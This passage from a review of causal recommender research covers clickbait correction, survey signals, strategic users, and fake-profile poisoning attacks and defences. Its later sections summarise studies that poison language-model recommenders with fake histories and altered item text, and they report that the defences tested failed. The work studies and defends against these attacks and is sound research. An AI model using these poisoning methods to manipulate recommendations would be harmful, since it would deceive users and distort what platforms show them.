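The tests use Llama-3.1-8B, a language model from Meta. The table shows the hit rate, the percentage of tests in which the top 20 recommendations contain the right item. Dr.DPO is a version of DPO that uses DRO.

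| Method | Yelp2018 (popularity) | MovieLens-10M (time) | Book-Crossing (exposure) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of eight main competitors | 1.64 | 0.87 | 0.98 |
| DPO | – | 0.81 | 0.39 |
| Dr.DPO | – | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Dr.DPO with the causal penalty | – | 0.98 | 0.75 |
| CausalDPO | 1.79 | 1.02 | 1.08 |

Zhao, Yang and colleagues report an average gain of 17% across their measures, but the hit rates are very low. On MovieLens-10M, CausalDPO finds the right film in about 10 of 1,000 tests, while the best competitor finds it in about 9. The Book-Crossing test also uses matrix factorisation to fill in missing ratings.

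More encouragingly, CausalDPO's lead over the best main competitor is larger on shifted tests than on ordinary ones. It is 17% with a shift and 9% without one on MovieLens-10M, and 10% and 5% on Book-Crossing. This is consistent with the penalty making the model more robust. Adding the penalty to Dr.DPO also improved its hit rate on both datasets.

On Yelp2018, most of the gain comes from the language model and ordinary fine-tuning. CausalDPO's hit rate in the top 10 is 1.53%, compared with 1.02% for the best competitor. But Zhao, Yang and colleagues' model reaches 1.47% with ordinary fine-tuning alone, so CausalDPO adds only 0.06 percentage points. Even without either, the language model scores 1.32%, more than any of the eight main competitors. This suggests that the competitors were poorly suited to the test or poorly tuned. Only one of them is a conventional recommender, and none simply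 recommends popular items.

The comparison with Dr.DPO is not a good test of DRO either. Dr.DPO is meant to protect DPO from noisy preference pairs, whereas these tests change the popularity, timing or exposure of items. DR-GNN is more relevant because it targets distribution shift directly, but it is a graph recommender and the CausalDPO comparison leaves it out.

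## Studies comparing clicks with what users wanted

A recommender that predicts clicks accurately, even after a shift, can still show people things they don't want. To measure this, researchers compare clicks with a second signal from the same user, such as a like, a finished video, a survey answer or a request to see less of something. The two signals often conflict. But the second signal is usually far rarer than clicks and is also incomplete, and some users click and like things to influence what the service shows them next.

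### Subtracting the effect of the title

Users decide whether to click on a video before they have watched it, so a misleading title can attract clicks that end in disappointment. Training on likes would avoid this, but few people leave any feedback after a click. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2020), in *Clicks can be Cheating*, therefore try to correct for clickbait using clicks alone. Their causal graph gives the title and cover an arrow of their own:

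```
title and cover, content  →  item as a whole
user, item as a whole     →  click
title and cover           →  click
```

Ordinary recommenders leave out the direct causal arrow from an item's title and cover to the click. They merge the title and content into one description of the item, so they can't represent a click caused only by the title.

The new model calculates two numbers for each user and item. The item score uses all the item's features, and the title factor, which lies between 0 and 1, uses only the title and cover. Their product is the predicted click score. To estimate what the title and cover would achieve alone, the method replaces the item score with c, the user's average item score over the whole catalogue. It then subtracts the result:

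corrected score = item score × title factor − c × title factor.

Here is an invented example with c = 0.5.

| Video | Item score | Title factor | Click score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dull, with a sensational title | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.54 | 0.09 |
| Good, with a plain title | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.20 |

The dull video has the higher click score, but the good one ranks first after the subtraction. The title still has some influence, because the corrected score equals (item score − c) × title factor. With c = 0.5, a video with an item score of 0.7 and a title factor of 0.9 gets 0.18, so it ranks above a video with 0.8 and 0.5, which gets 0.15. If the model added the item score and title factor instead, the subtraction would remove the title's direct effect completely. One additive version did slightly better in the researchers' tests.

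A more serious problem is that the item score also comes from clicks, which users make before seeing the content. Content can still predict clicks because it correlates with things users do see, such as the category or the uploader. But the training data don't show whether anyone enjoyed the content, so we can tell whether the corrected score is closer to satisfaction only by comparing it with a signal other than clicks.

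Wang, Feng and colleagues made that comparison on two datasets. In the TikTok data, 18,855 users clicked on videos 1.49 million times, and 39% of the clicks led to a "like", which here means a thumbs-up, a favourite or watching to the end. The Adressa data contain 1.44 million clicks on news articles, and 69% of them count as likes because the reader stayed for more than 30 seconds. The test set contains only held-out clicks that ended in likes, and every method uses the same underlying recommender. The table shows Recall@20.

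| Method | TikTok | Adressa |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training on clicks | 0.0635 | 0.1612 |
| Content features only | 0.0628 | 0.1573 |
| Inverse propensity | 0.0582 | 0.1378 |
| Training on liked clicks only | 0.0520 | 0.1611 |
| New graph, no subtraction | 0.0665 | 0.1698 |
| New graph with subtraction | 0.0683 | 0.1712 |

The full method raises recall by 8% on TikTok and 6% on Adressa. Most of the gain comes from training with the extra arrow. The subtraction contributes about three eighths of the gain on TikTok and a seventh on Adressa. Ignoring titles doesn't help, presumably because they also contain accurate information about the item.

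Recall on liked items tests for clickbait only indirectly, because the only penalty for recommending a disappointing video is that it takes up a place on the list. The researchers also admit that items with attractive titles are more likely to be in the test set, since it includes only clicked items.

In the first of two more direct checks on Adressa, the corrected recommender suggested articles with low ratios of likes to clicks less often, and articles with high ratios more often. For the second, the researchers made a fake twin of each test article, with the same content but the title features of a random article that most of its readers had abandoned. The corrected recommender usually put a larger gap between the original and its twin than a recommender with ordinary training did. This suggests that it penalises mismatched titles, although a twin may also rank lower because its title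 is about something the reader doesn't care about.

### Using one trusted signal

In *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020) model whether an item has value to the user as a hidden yes-or-no variable that affects whether the user clicks, replies, shares or lingers. They aim to estimate the probability that the user values the item given all this behaviour. A service could then use that probability as its training target instead of clicks.

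This probability can't be estimated from the log alone, just as a rating's error rate can't be estimated from a single recorded rating. The engineers therefore need an anchor, one behaviour whose relation to value they are willing to assume. For Twitter notifications, the researchers chose the "See less often" button and assumed that nobody presses it on a notification they value. They rejected the favourite button because people also use it to bookmark a tweet or end a conversation.

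For each combination b of the other behaviours, the log gives the left-hand sides of two equations:

- P(pressed, b) = P(pressed | b, valued) · P(b, valued) + P(pressed | b, not valued) · P(b, not valued)
- P(not pressed, b) = P(not pressed | b, valued) · P(b, valued) + P(not pressed | b, not valued) · P(b, not valued)

If we know how often users press the button on valued and on unvalued items, the only unknowns are P(b, valued) and P(b, not valued). Two equations determine both, as long as the rates differ.

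Milli, Belli and Hardt estimate pressing rates by comparing notifications that Twitter's algorithm chose with ones that Twitter sent at random. They assume that users value half of the chosen notifications and none of the random ones. As an invented example, suppose users open 20% of the random notifications and 5,000 of 10,000 chosen ones. If they open unvalued notifications equally often in both groups, they opened 1,000 of the 5,000 unvalued chosen notifications. The other 4,000 they opened were valued, so they opened 80% of the 5,000 valued ones.

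Now suppose that users pressed the button on 100 of the opened notifications. By assumption, all of these were unvalued, so users pressed the button on 100 of the 1,000 opened, unvalued notifications, or 10%. Suppose also that 1,000 of the opened notifications got a reply, and users pressed the button on 10 of those. At that rate, about 100 of the 1,000 must have been unvalued, so an opened notification that got a reply has about a 90% chance of being valued.

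The method makes three assumptions about the anchor:

- The pressing rate depends on value, whatever else the user did.
- Pressing the button doesn't cause any of the other recorded behaviours.
- Once a user has pressed the button, the chance that they value the item is the same whether or not they opened it first.

The calculation for replies also relies on the graph having no arrow from replying to the button. It therefore assumes that, among people who opened a notification they didn't value, those who replied press the button as often as those who didn't. If people who reply in anger press it less often because they want the argument to continue, the method will overestimate the value of a reply.

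The researchers fitted the model to three days of notifications to millions of users. They compared three graphs, all starting from a 50% chance of value. The table shows the estimated chance of value after each behaviour.

| Behaviour | Behaviours unrelated, given value | No arrow from opening to button | Full graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicked in the app | 0 | 0.32 | 0.65 |
| Opened from the home screen | 0 | 0.44 | 0.69 |
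| Watched the video | 0 | 0.25 | 0.77 |
| Clicked a link | 0 | 0.32 | 0.84 |
| Replied | 0.36 | 0.57 | 0.93 |
| Stayed over 12 seconds | 0 | 0.25 | 0.95 |

The zeros replace negative probabilities, which the simplest model produced for almost every behaviour. In the middle column, most behaviours seem to make value less likely. This happens because people often open a notification to find out what it is before they press the button. In the invented example, suppose users also pressed the button on 80 of the 4,000 unopened, unvalued notifications. The overall pressing rate for unvalued notifications is then 180/5,000 = 3.6%. A model that applies this rate to the opened notifications will estimate that about 2,800 of the 5,000 opened notifications were unvalued, when the true number is 1,000.

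The full graph gives believable numbers, but Milli, Belli and Hardt chose it after a simpler graph had given unbelievable ones, so the numbers' believability is weak evidence that they are right. The researchers suggest checking whether the estimates predict what users say they value in surveys, but report no such check. The comparison with random notifications is also weak. In the example, it puts the share of opened notifications that users valued at 80% before the button enters the calculation. The researchers acknowledge that if Twitter had trained its algorithm to get clicks, some of the extra clicks would have nothing to do with value. The method would still count those clicks as value.

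### Asking users

A survey can provide a second signal of what users want, alongside clicks, without a model of hidden value. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) compared Twitter's engagement-based ranking with a reverse-chronological feed. Users did not prefer the political tweets that the algorithm selected. Ranking by users' stated preferences reduced angry and partisan content, but may have shown people more of what they already agreed with.

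Some platforms also train their recommenders on survey answers. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a one-question survey, shown in randomly chosen viewing sessions, about how well a video matches the viewer's interests. Meta's earlier rules for inferring interest had a precision of 48.3%, so viewers disagreed with more than half of the matches that the rules identified. A model trained on the answers reached 63.2%. In a live test with over 10 million users, adding this model to the ranking raised the number of high survey ratings by 5.4% and cut the number of low ones by 6.84%.

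Users' survey answers depend on which question they are asked. In *Retentive Relevance*, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) ran three separate surveys on a large social media platform in 18 countries, each with between 58,872 and 76,263 responses. One asked whether the video matched the user's interests, another whether it was worth their time, and the third how likely they were to return for more posts like it. Average answers to the third question correlated at 0.58 and 0.63 with those to the other two, so the questions overlap but are not interchangeable.

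A model with detailed behavioural data predicted whether a user came back the next day with 78% accuracy. Adding the question about returning raised this to 83%, while the other two questions made almost no difference. This gives platforms a good reason to ask about returning, but the answer isn't necessarily the best measure of what people want, because someone may expect to return to videos they consider a waste of time.

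Surveys also have missing data. Bakhshi and colleagues showed their survey at random, including after skipped videos, and weighted each answer by the inverse of the user's estimated probability of responding. As with ratings, hidden confounders can still bias the weighted answers. If annoyed users tend to dismiss the survey, and recorded features such as age group, region and past activity don't identify them, the weighted answers will be too favourable.

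*Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a survey at Kuaishou with a larger gap, because viewers see the question "Are you satisfied with this video?" only after seven seconds or half of the video. Someone who abandons a misleading one-minute video after three seconds never gets the question. Overlap therefore fails for some of the worst recommendations: they have no chance of being rated, and no weighting can restore the missing answers. The survey appears on about 0.5% of views, and viewers click on it in fewer than 2% of those, which gives fewer than one answer per 10,000 views.

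Li, He and colleagues give the survey its own small set of parameters so that the behavioural data doesn't overwhelm the few survey answers. They then use a version of direct preference optimisation to move the main ranking towards the survey answers. In a seven-day live test in two parts of the app, "satisfied" answers rose by 0.9% and 0.5%, and "dissatisfied" ones fell by 0.7% and 1.1%. The new ranking may have changed who watched for long enough to see the question, which would affect these figures.

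Several of the same Kuaishou researchers also worked on a method that doesn't use survey answers in training. In *Uncertainty as Remedy*, Shao, Yu and colleagues (2026) note that predicted clicks, watch time and likes often rank the same two videos in opposite orders. They give such pairs more weight, arguing that the easy pairs otherwise dominate training. They report that the resulting rankings agree better with questionnaire answers. But the disagreement doesn't show which signal is right, and the extra weight applies to both the misleading signal and the accurate one.

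Researchers can also ask people before they choose. *You Know What You Will Like*, a November 2026 study of the film site MovieLens, found that people predict their own ratings better than recommenders do. Most of the films they rated were among the recommender's top hundred for them, and within that group the site's predictions barely distinguished the films a member would like from the rest. However, members left most of the prompts unanswered, and the most confident members were somewhat too optimistic.

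What people say they want can also be misleading. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) asked young adults to browse a mock feed of eight posts and then divide a budget of coins among the types of content they would like to see. It recorded a gap when someone engaged with low-quality news but gave that type at most one coin. This measure can't distinguish someone who regrets the click from someone who was embarrassed to spend coins on gossip.

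Extra clicks can also reflect real interest. In an experiment on a news site, *Controlled Personalization in Legacy Media Online Services* (2025) found that personalised ranking raised the click-through rate by over 14%. Readers cancelled clicks as often as before, still read about half of each article and spent 1.67% longer on it, so the additional clicks don't look like clickbait. But clicks per user rose only slightly. Much of the 14% came from readers scrolling past fewer articles, which lowers the denominator of the click-through rate.

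### Users who steer their recommendations

All these comparisons treat a click or a like as a reaction to the item. A user may instead like a mediocre song to get more from the same artist, or ignore a guilty pleasure to keep it from filling the feed. Such users are genuine and have honest aims, unlike the operators of fake accounts. In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) tested whether people adapt their behaviour in this way.

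The researchers recruited 750 people online and analysed the 657 who remained after excluding technical failures, failed attention checks and extreme outliers. Participants used a purpose-built music player for two five-minute sessions. At the start, the researchers told a random half that they would get personal recommendations at the end, and told the rest only that the study was about the general population's taste in music. Before the second session, they also randomly divided participants into three groups. They told one that the algorithm would now give more weight to likes and dislikes, another that it would give more weight to listening time, and the third nothing new. The player picked songs at random throughout, so differences between groups could not come from the songs.

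People who believed that likes mattered liked or disliked 11.7 songs on average, compared with 6.4 for those who believed that listening time mattered. The promise of recommendations led to 3.6 more likes and dislikes per person, 3.0 more skips within five seconds of a song's start, and 6.9 more clicks on other controls. Participants who expected recommendations also spent less time on each song, as if to get through more songs and teach the algorithm faster.

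Participants might just have done what they thought the researchers wanted. Cen and colleagues reply that the listening-time group gave 3.0 fewer likes and dislikes than the group that was told nothing new, although its instructions didn't mention likes. They add that the promise of recommendations gave no hint about which actions counted. These answers are reasonable, but the theory also implies that knowing what the algorithm tracks should matter most to people who expect something from it, and the study found no clear sign of this. Some participants may have brought habits from services like Spotify, and others may have followed instructions.

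The experiment also measured how much feedback people gave, but this doesn't show whether the feedback was true, since someone who presses "like" more often may only be reporting real preferences more fully. Evidence of misleading feedback comes from a survey afterwards, in which one participant admitted pressing "like" on a song they hated in order to hear similar bands. About 47% of participants described this kind of behaviour on their own accounts, 28% did not, and the other answers were unclear. The 47% figure is rough because the question gave examples of strategic behaviour and the researchers used ChatGPT to classify the answers. Across ten ChatGPT sessions, the share had a standard deviation of 19 percentage points.

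*Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025) reports that people now consciously change behaviour that researchers used to consider natural, which makes it harder to distinguish explicit feedback, such as ratings, from implicit feedback, such as viewing time.

For a causal model, strategic behaviour adds another cause of the response:

```
user, item                        →  response
recommender                       →  belief about the recommender
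belief about the recommender      →  response
```

Most of the models described so far lack the last two arrows. In those models, replacing the recommender changes exposure but not the response to a given item. Suppose fans of a genre press "like" on 60% of its songs while they think the service learns from likes, and on 30% after the service announces that it will learn from listening time instead. Under a model fitted to the old log, the drop will look as if many fans have lost interest, although nobody's taste has changed.

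Showing items at random doesn't solve this. Every song in the music experiment was chosen at random, and people still responded differently depending on what they believed about the algorithm. Responses to random items are unbiased only for the recommender users thought they were dealing with. Comparing months or regions won't reveal the problem if they all used the same recommender. A service could add the recommender to its causal graph as a recorded cause, but it would need data from several recommenders to estimate the effect, and a new one has no data until it goes live.

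Even then, more likes don't necessarily mean a better recommender. Cen and colleagues point out that users who dislike a new algorithm's suggestions may press "like" more often to push it towards something else. The same reasoning applies to the anchor on Twitter. A user who enjoyed a notification but fears getting ten more like it has a good reason to press "See less often", and the model will record that they didn't value it.

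## Experiments with fake users and fake ratings

People create fake accounts to push a product into other people's recommendations or to push a competitor's product out. Unlike a listener who presses "like" to steer their own recommendations, a fake account has no tastes for a service to learn. Yan and Van Roy (2018), in *Manipulation Robustness of Collaborative Filtering Systems*, describe a case in which someone manipulated Amazon's recommender so that it also showed a sex manual for gay men to people who viewed a Christian evangelist's spiritual guide.

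To measure such effects, researchers take a public dataset, choose one or more target items and add a small proportion of fake profiles. They then retrain the recommender and measure each target's exposure rate, which is the share of genuine users who have it in, say, their top 20 recommendations. The effect of the attack is the difference between this rate and the rate for a recommender trained on clean data. The experiment doesn't include registering the fake accounts or getting them past a platform's fraud checks.

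### Effects on ordinary recommenders

Attacks with 1% fake users have a noticeable but modest effect. *Sharpness-Aware Poisoning* (Xie, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared many attacks on MovieLens-1M. The strongest raised the targets' exposure rate from 6.1% to 8.1% for a matrix factorisation model, and from 4.2% to 6.6% for LightGCN. A simple attack with no optimisation barely changed the rate for matrix factorisation.

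The result depends heavily on the target's popularity. For popular films, the exposure rate in the matrix factorisation model rose from 8.7% to as much as 14.3%. For unpopular ones, it rose from 0.3% to 0.6% at most. Fake accounts alone brought unpopular items to very few people, although obscure sellers may have the most to gain from an attack.

Many researchers have doubted that such attacks are practical, because 1% of a large platform's users is a lot of accounts. *IndirectAD* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) therefore tested much smaller shares. The table shows the percentage of users the attacker wanted to reach who had the target in their top 20 recommendations from a matrix factorisation model.

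| Dataset | Fake accounts (0.1%) | Before | After | Fake accounts (0.05%) | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Books | 10 | 0 | 1.14 | 5 | 0 | 0.38 |
| Amazon Arts | 9 | 0.01 | 0.73 | 4 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Steam games | 15 | 0 | 0.83 | 7 | 0 | 0.83 |
| MovieLens-1M | 3 | 5.36 | 6.51 | 1 | 5.82 | 6.20 |

An older attack with the same number of accounts had no effect on Amazon Books, so the new one is stronger. But the percentages for Amazon Books fit a target group of 1,050 users, which would mean that ten fake accounts reached only 12 people and five reached only 4. The single fake account on MovieLens-1M raised exposure by 0.38 points, which is less than the difference between the two clean results.

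The Amazon Books attack also targeted a group of users with similar tastes. When the attacker tried to reach a random third of all users, the exposure rate with 0.05% fake accounts was only 0.01%. On a platform with a million users, 0.05% would be 500 accounts. These experiments don't show whether success on a platform that size would depend on the share of fake accounts or on their number. Mao and colleagues also stress that a low share doesn't remove obstacles such as bot detection.

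### Effects on language-model recommenders

Much larger effects appear in recommenders built on language models, although the experiments measure something different. In *VENOMREC*, Guan, Hao and colleagues (2026) attacked a model that reads items' descriptions and images as well as users' histories. With 0.1% of users compromised, the target's top-20 exposure rate rose from zero to 72% on Amazon clothing, 58% on sports goods and 87% on toys. These figures are weak evidence about fake ratings alone, because the attack altered text and images as well as interactions. On the clothing data, attacks that changed only interactions reached at most 13%.

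The researchers tried three defences on the clothing data. A filter for suspicious user histories left the exposure rate at 72%, cleaning up the text reduced it to 71%, and a check based on word frequency reduced it to 68%. In a second test setting, the best of the three reduced exposure from 73% to 64%. In the first setting, cleaning up the text raised the target's exposure in the top five from 12% to 15%. A service that monitored only overall accuracy would probably miss the attack, because the share of tests with the right item in the top 20 fell only from 34.2% to 33.8%.

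*AlignPoison* (Zhang, Duan and colleagues, 2026) studied generative recommenders, which produce an item's identifier piece by piece instead of scoring a list of candidates. Adding 0.5% fake histories raised the target item's top-10 hit rate by 37 percentage points on industrial supplies, 22 on office products and 23 on short videos. These figures cover only users whose latest interaction was with one particular item the attacker chose. A cruder attack without this condition raised the hit rate by at most 1.3 points, even with twice as many fake histories.

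They also tested a standard detector of fake profiles. When set to flag 1% of genuine users, it flagged between 0% and 1.2% of the fake ones, which is about as good as flagging accounts at random.

### How causal corrections can amplify an attack

Causal corrections for missing or noisy ratings assume that every rating comes from a real preference, even if it was recorded wrongly. In an invented example, 1,000 people could rate an obscure item, 10% of them would like it, and each rates it with probability 0.01. On average, the log then contains one like and nine dislikes. An attacker adds five fake likes, which reflect no real preference.

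Under inverse propensity weighting, every rating of this item counts 100 times. The five fake likes therefore count as 500 people. Here are the estimates of the share of people who like the item:

| Estimator | Without fake likes | With five fake likes |
|---|---|---|
| Raw share of likes | 10% | 40% |
| Inverse propensity | 10% | 60% |
| Self-normalised inverse propensity | 10% | 40% |
| Doubly robust, correct imputation | 10% | 55% |
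| Inverse propensity, clipped at 0.1 | 1% | 6% |
| Doubly robust, correct imputation, clipped at 0.1 | 10% | 14.5% |

The propensities are correct for genuine users throughout, and the doubly robust estimator also has a perfect imputation model, but neither helps against false records. The self-normalised estimator does no worse than the raw share here, but only because all the ratings have the same weight. In a full training run, each fake like would still count 100 times as much as a rating with a propensity of 1, so the fake likes could distort the parameters that the item shares with other items.

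Noise correction fails for a similar reason. Suppose 20% of true likes are recorded as dislikes and 10% of true dislikes as likes. An item that 10% of people like then has a recorded like rate of 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 17%, and the correction recovers the true value:

(0.17 − 0.1) / 0.7 = 10%.

If half of the item's ratings are fake likes, its recorded like rate is 0.5 × 17% + 0.5 × 100% = 58.5%. The correction now gives

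(0.585 − 0.1) / 0.7 = 69%,

which is further from the truth than the uncorrected figure. The formula stretches differences between recorded rates to undo the blurring caused by honest errors, and it stretches the effect of the attack as well. If four fifths of the ratings were fake, the corrected like rate would be 105%, which would at least tell an engineer that something was wrong.

An attack on one item can also distort the correction for others. The method that estimates error rates from extreme predictions assumes that the highest predicted like rate equals one minus the false negative rate. If fake likes push that prediction from 80% to 95%, the estimated false negative rate falls from 20% to 5%. An honest item with a recorded like rate of 45% would then get a corrected rate of 41% instead of 50%.

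Adjusting for popularity could weaken or strengthen an attack. In the model that multiplies a match score by popularity, fake interactions make the target look more popular without making genuine users click on it more. The fitted match score should therefore fall for those users, and a ranking by match alone may resist the attack. But if the service multiplies the match score by forecast popularity, the fake interactions help the target, and a forecast that extrapolates the latest rise would increase their effect.

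Denoising methods that treat high-loss clicks as noise have the most awkward problem, because they may tend to keep the fake clicks. In *Trust-GRS*, Mu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained LightGCN on data containing fake profiles from nine attacks. In all nine cases, the loss fell faster on the fake data than on the real data. They suspect this is because the fake users are few and resemble one another.

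### Clipping, trusted data and authenticity

In the example, clipping propensities at 0.1 makes the five fake likes count as 50 people instead of 500. It reduces the weight of the ten genuine ratings by the same factor, so the fake likes still make up a third of the item's total weight. Clipping works well only in the last row of the table, where a correct imputation model supplies the information lost by clipping. In practice, the imputation model would learn from the same poisoned log.

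Trusted data address the problem more directly. If the service asks 20 randomly chosen people it knows are genuine, about two will like the item, giving an estimate of 10% with a standard error of 7 percentage points. That is enough to reject an estimate of 69%. But no service can do this for every item, and showing items at random does not help if fake accounts are among those that respond.

A list of known fake accounts is another form of trusted data. *Towards Adversarially Robust Recommendation from Adaptive Fraudster Detection* (2022) attacks a recommender designed to resist fraud, then proposes a replacement. The paper assumes that the service can reliably identify some of the fake users before training, and reports that the new recommender works even when only 30% of them are identified. The defender doesn't need to know which items the attacker is promoting.

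The most natural causal solution is to include the account's authenticity in the graph:

```
user, item          →  true preference
true preference     →  rating
authenticity        →  rating
attacker's target   →  rating
```

For a genuine account, the rating depends on the true preference. For a fake one, it depends on the attacker's target. If q is the share of an item's ratings that are fake, and all the fake ones are likes, then

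recorded like rate = (1 − q) × genuine like rate + q.

With q = 0.5, a recorded rate of 58.5% implies a recorded rate of 17% among genuine ratings, and the ordinary noise correction then gives the true 10%. The two corrections work if applied in this order. However, the result is sensitive to q, and an engineer who thought that 40% of the ratings were fake would get 30% instead of 10%.

The service can't determine q from the item's like rate alone. A recorded rate of 58.5% could come from an item that 10% of people like and an attacker has promoted, or from an item that 69% of people like and no attacker has promoted. To distinguish them, the service needs evidence about the accounts, such as how they registered or which other items they rated. Adding authenticity to the graph shows where to use this evidence in the calculation, but the service still has to collect it.

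### Defences that use causal ideas

Published tests of causal defences against fake profiles seem to be scarce. One attempt, called ConsisRec, comes from Mo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Recommendation against Shilling Attacks via List Consistency and Counterfactual Neighbor Analysis*. It takes the output of an existing recommender and reranks it:

1. It links each user to a long list of items that the existing recommender suggests for them.
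2. It learns a vector for each user and item by passing information along these links.
3. It repeatedly deletes a random 30% of the links and measures how far each vector moves.
4. It treats users and items whose vectors move a lot as suspicious, and reduces their influence on their neighbours.

The weight of a user or item is 1 − σ(βr), where r is the running average of these movements, σ is the logistic function, and β sets how strongly instability lowers the weight. A perfectly stable user has a weight of 0.5, and the weight approaches zero as r grows. No user is removed outright, so a genuine user who looks suspicious keeps some influence.

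The deletions test the model's sensitivity and require no causal account of how genuine and fake ratings arise. Mo and colleagues call them counterfactual because they show what a user's vector would have been without certain neighbours. The test assumes that genuine users have stable vectors. But a genuine user with rare tastes may depend on a few unusual links and look unstable, and an attacker who copies ordinary behaviour may look stable.

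ConsisRec's preliminary results are encouraging. With fake profiles making up 1% of the data, it recommended more accurately than the original recommender did without any attack. However, a recommender can become more accurate overall while still showing the attacker's item to too many people. The gain may also come largely from the reranking, which is meant to improve recommendations even without fake users.

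Attackers can use causal methods too. *Uplift Modeling for Target User Attacks on Recommender Systems* (2024) uses estimates of causal effects to choose which users to target.

### Weighting users by trust

Some defences estimate authenticity without calling it a causal variable. The simplest deletes suspicious accounts before training, but Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Securing Recommender System via Cooperative Training* that this inevitably removes genuine users too. They instead train three models that improve one another's data.

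Mu and colleagues measured the harm done by deleting suspected fake data, using ratings from the Chinese site Douban. They trained LightGCN for five rounds on data containing fake profiles, then removed the data with the lowest loss. All of the removed data was fake when they removed 0.5% of the dataset, but about a third was genuine when they removed 10%. Deleting more data weakened the attack but didn't stop it, and recommendation quality fell by up to 41%.

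Their method, Trust-GRS, therefore starts with the 0.5% of users with the lowest loss, looks for items that unusually many of them share, and gives each item a probability of being a target. A user's probability of being fake is the average of these probabilities over the items in their history. This can expose fake users outside the initial 0.5% who promote the same targets. The recommender then gives suspicious users and items less influence when it passes information between neighbours.

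The researchers tested Trust-GRS against 12 attacks on three datasets, with 5% fake users. It reduced the targets' exposure in the top 50 to zero in every case. On LightGCN this reduction was usually small, because most attacks gave the targets an exposure rate of only about 0.2% without any defence. The results are more convincing for recommenders that also use contrastive learning, a training method that spreads users and items further apart. The table shows the targets' exposure rate, in per cent, under one of the strongest attacks on MovieLens-1M. Degree-SAD removes profiles that it classifies as fake, and AntiFU learns from examples of known attacks.

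| Recommender | No defence | Degree-SAD | AntiFU | Trust-GRS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LightGCN | 0.29 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0 |
| SGL | 3.7 | 3.2 | 1.2 | 0 |
| SimGCL | 9.5 | 7.2 | 0.01 | 0 |
| XSimGCL | 9.0 | 4.5 | 9.1 | 0 |

AntiFU nearly eliminates the attack's effect on SimGCL but doesn't reduce it on XSimGCL, so a defence that works for one recommender may fail for a similar one.

Trust-GRS treats items above a set threshold as targets. At the researchers' setting of 0.6, all the attacks failed. At 0.8, three of the strongest attacks still had some effect on MovieLens-1M. Thresholds below 0.6 also stop the attacks, but they reduce recommendation quality by up to 31% because the method starts to treat genuine data as untrustworthy. A service would have to choose the threshold without knowing whether it was under attack or which attack it faced.

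An attacker who knows about the defence could also try to make fake users' losses look normal. Mu and colleagues suggest that future work on attacks could smooth out the differences between real and fake data. The zeros in their results show that Trust-GRS stops 12 existing attacks, none of which was designed to evade it.

Adversarial training has the same weakness. It exposes a model to deliberately harmful changes so that the model learns to predict well despite them. In *PORE*, Jia, Liu and colleagues (2023) note that several researchers have adapted the method to recommenders, but that it offers no guarantee against an attack designed to overcome it.

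### Guarantees against any attack

Some defences come with a proof that covers every possible set of fake ratings. Yan and Van Roy prove such a result for what they call linear algorithms. If a share r of the profiles is fake, the predictions of a linear algorithm come from a mixture of two distributions:

P(mixture) = (1 − r) · P(learned from honest data) + r · P(learned from fake data).

The second term can't be negative, so the mixture gives any sequence of ratings at least 1 − r times the probability that honest data alone would give it. The logarithm of the ratio between the two is therefore at most ln(1/(1 − r)). This limits the total distortion over a user's first n ratings, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, so the average distortion satisfies

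average distortion ≤ (1/n) · ln( 1/(1 − r) ).

As a user rates more products, their ratings fit the honest part of the mixture more clearly, and the fake part matters less. Suppose a service predicts likes and dislikes correctly 80% of the time without manipulation. If 10% of the profiles are fake, the bound guarantees 75% accuracy, on average, for users who have rated at least 21 products. If half are fake, the same guarantee requires 139 ratings.

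The bound does not hold for nearest-neighbour algorithms, which base predictions on the most similar users. Fake users can remain among a person's neighbours even after the fake ratings have led to bad predictions. In tests with fake profiles added to Netflix ratings, a nearest-neighbour algorithm far exceeded the bound, while two algorithms of the kinds Yan and Van Roy recommend stayed below it.

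An attacker usually cares about only one product, but the guarantee is an average over products, so it offers little protection to any one of them. With 10% fake profiles, the total distortion over all 21 ratings is at most 0.105. If all of it fell on a single product, the bound would allow the predicted chance of a like to shift by more than 20 percentage points.

PORE, the method of Jia and colleagues, works with any recommender. It trains many copies, each on a small random sample of users, and lets them vote:

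1. Draw a random sample of users, such as 500 of the roughly 6,000 in MovieLens-1M.
2. Train a recommender on this sample alone, and let it recommend one item to each user in the sample.
3. Repeat this up to 100,000 times.
4. Recommend to each user the ten items with the most votes.

A single fake user appears in only about 8% of such samples, so it can't affect most of the votes. With ten fake users, about 58% of the samples contain at least one, so the guarantee weakens as the number of fake users grows. For a given number of fake users, Jia and colleagues calculate how many of a user's ten recommendations must stay the same whatever ratings the fake users give. They also calculate the minimum precision and recall under any such attack.

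The protection reduces accuracy little, if at all, when there is no attack. On MovieLens-1M, precision in the top ten fell from 0.270 to 0.263 with one type of recommender and rose from 0.324 to 0.363 with another. The protection does require more computation, since the service has to train thousands of recommenders instead of one. The researchers used only 1,000 for the larger MovieLens-10M, although more recommenders give stronger guarantees.

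The calculation is also pessimistic because it allows each fake user to rate every item in the catalogue. Accounts that did this would be easy to spot. Jia and colleagues suggest that limiting the number of ratings per account would allow stronger guarantees.

PORE protects against attacks that try to make recommendations worse in general, but most of the attacks above try to promote a particular item. Even if nine of a user's ten recommendations are certain to survive, the attacker's product could take the tenth place for every user. Jia and colleagues leave to future work a guaranteed limit on how many genuine users see the promoted item.

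## Trials on live platforms

Most of the evidence so far comes from stored logs and simulations. In a live trial, or A/B test, hidden confounders can't bias the comparison between two recommenders, because users are assigned to them at random. Spotify has published a large trial of a causal method designed for distribution shift, in which listening clearly rose. However, the trial compared two complete models, so it doesn't show whether the causal reasoning behind the new one caused the increase.

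### The Spotify objective

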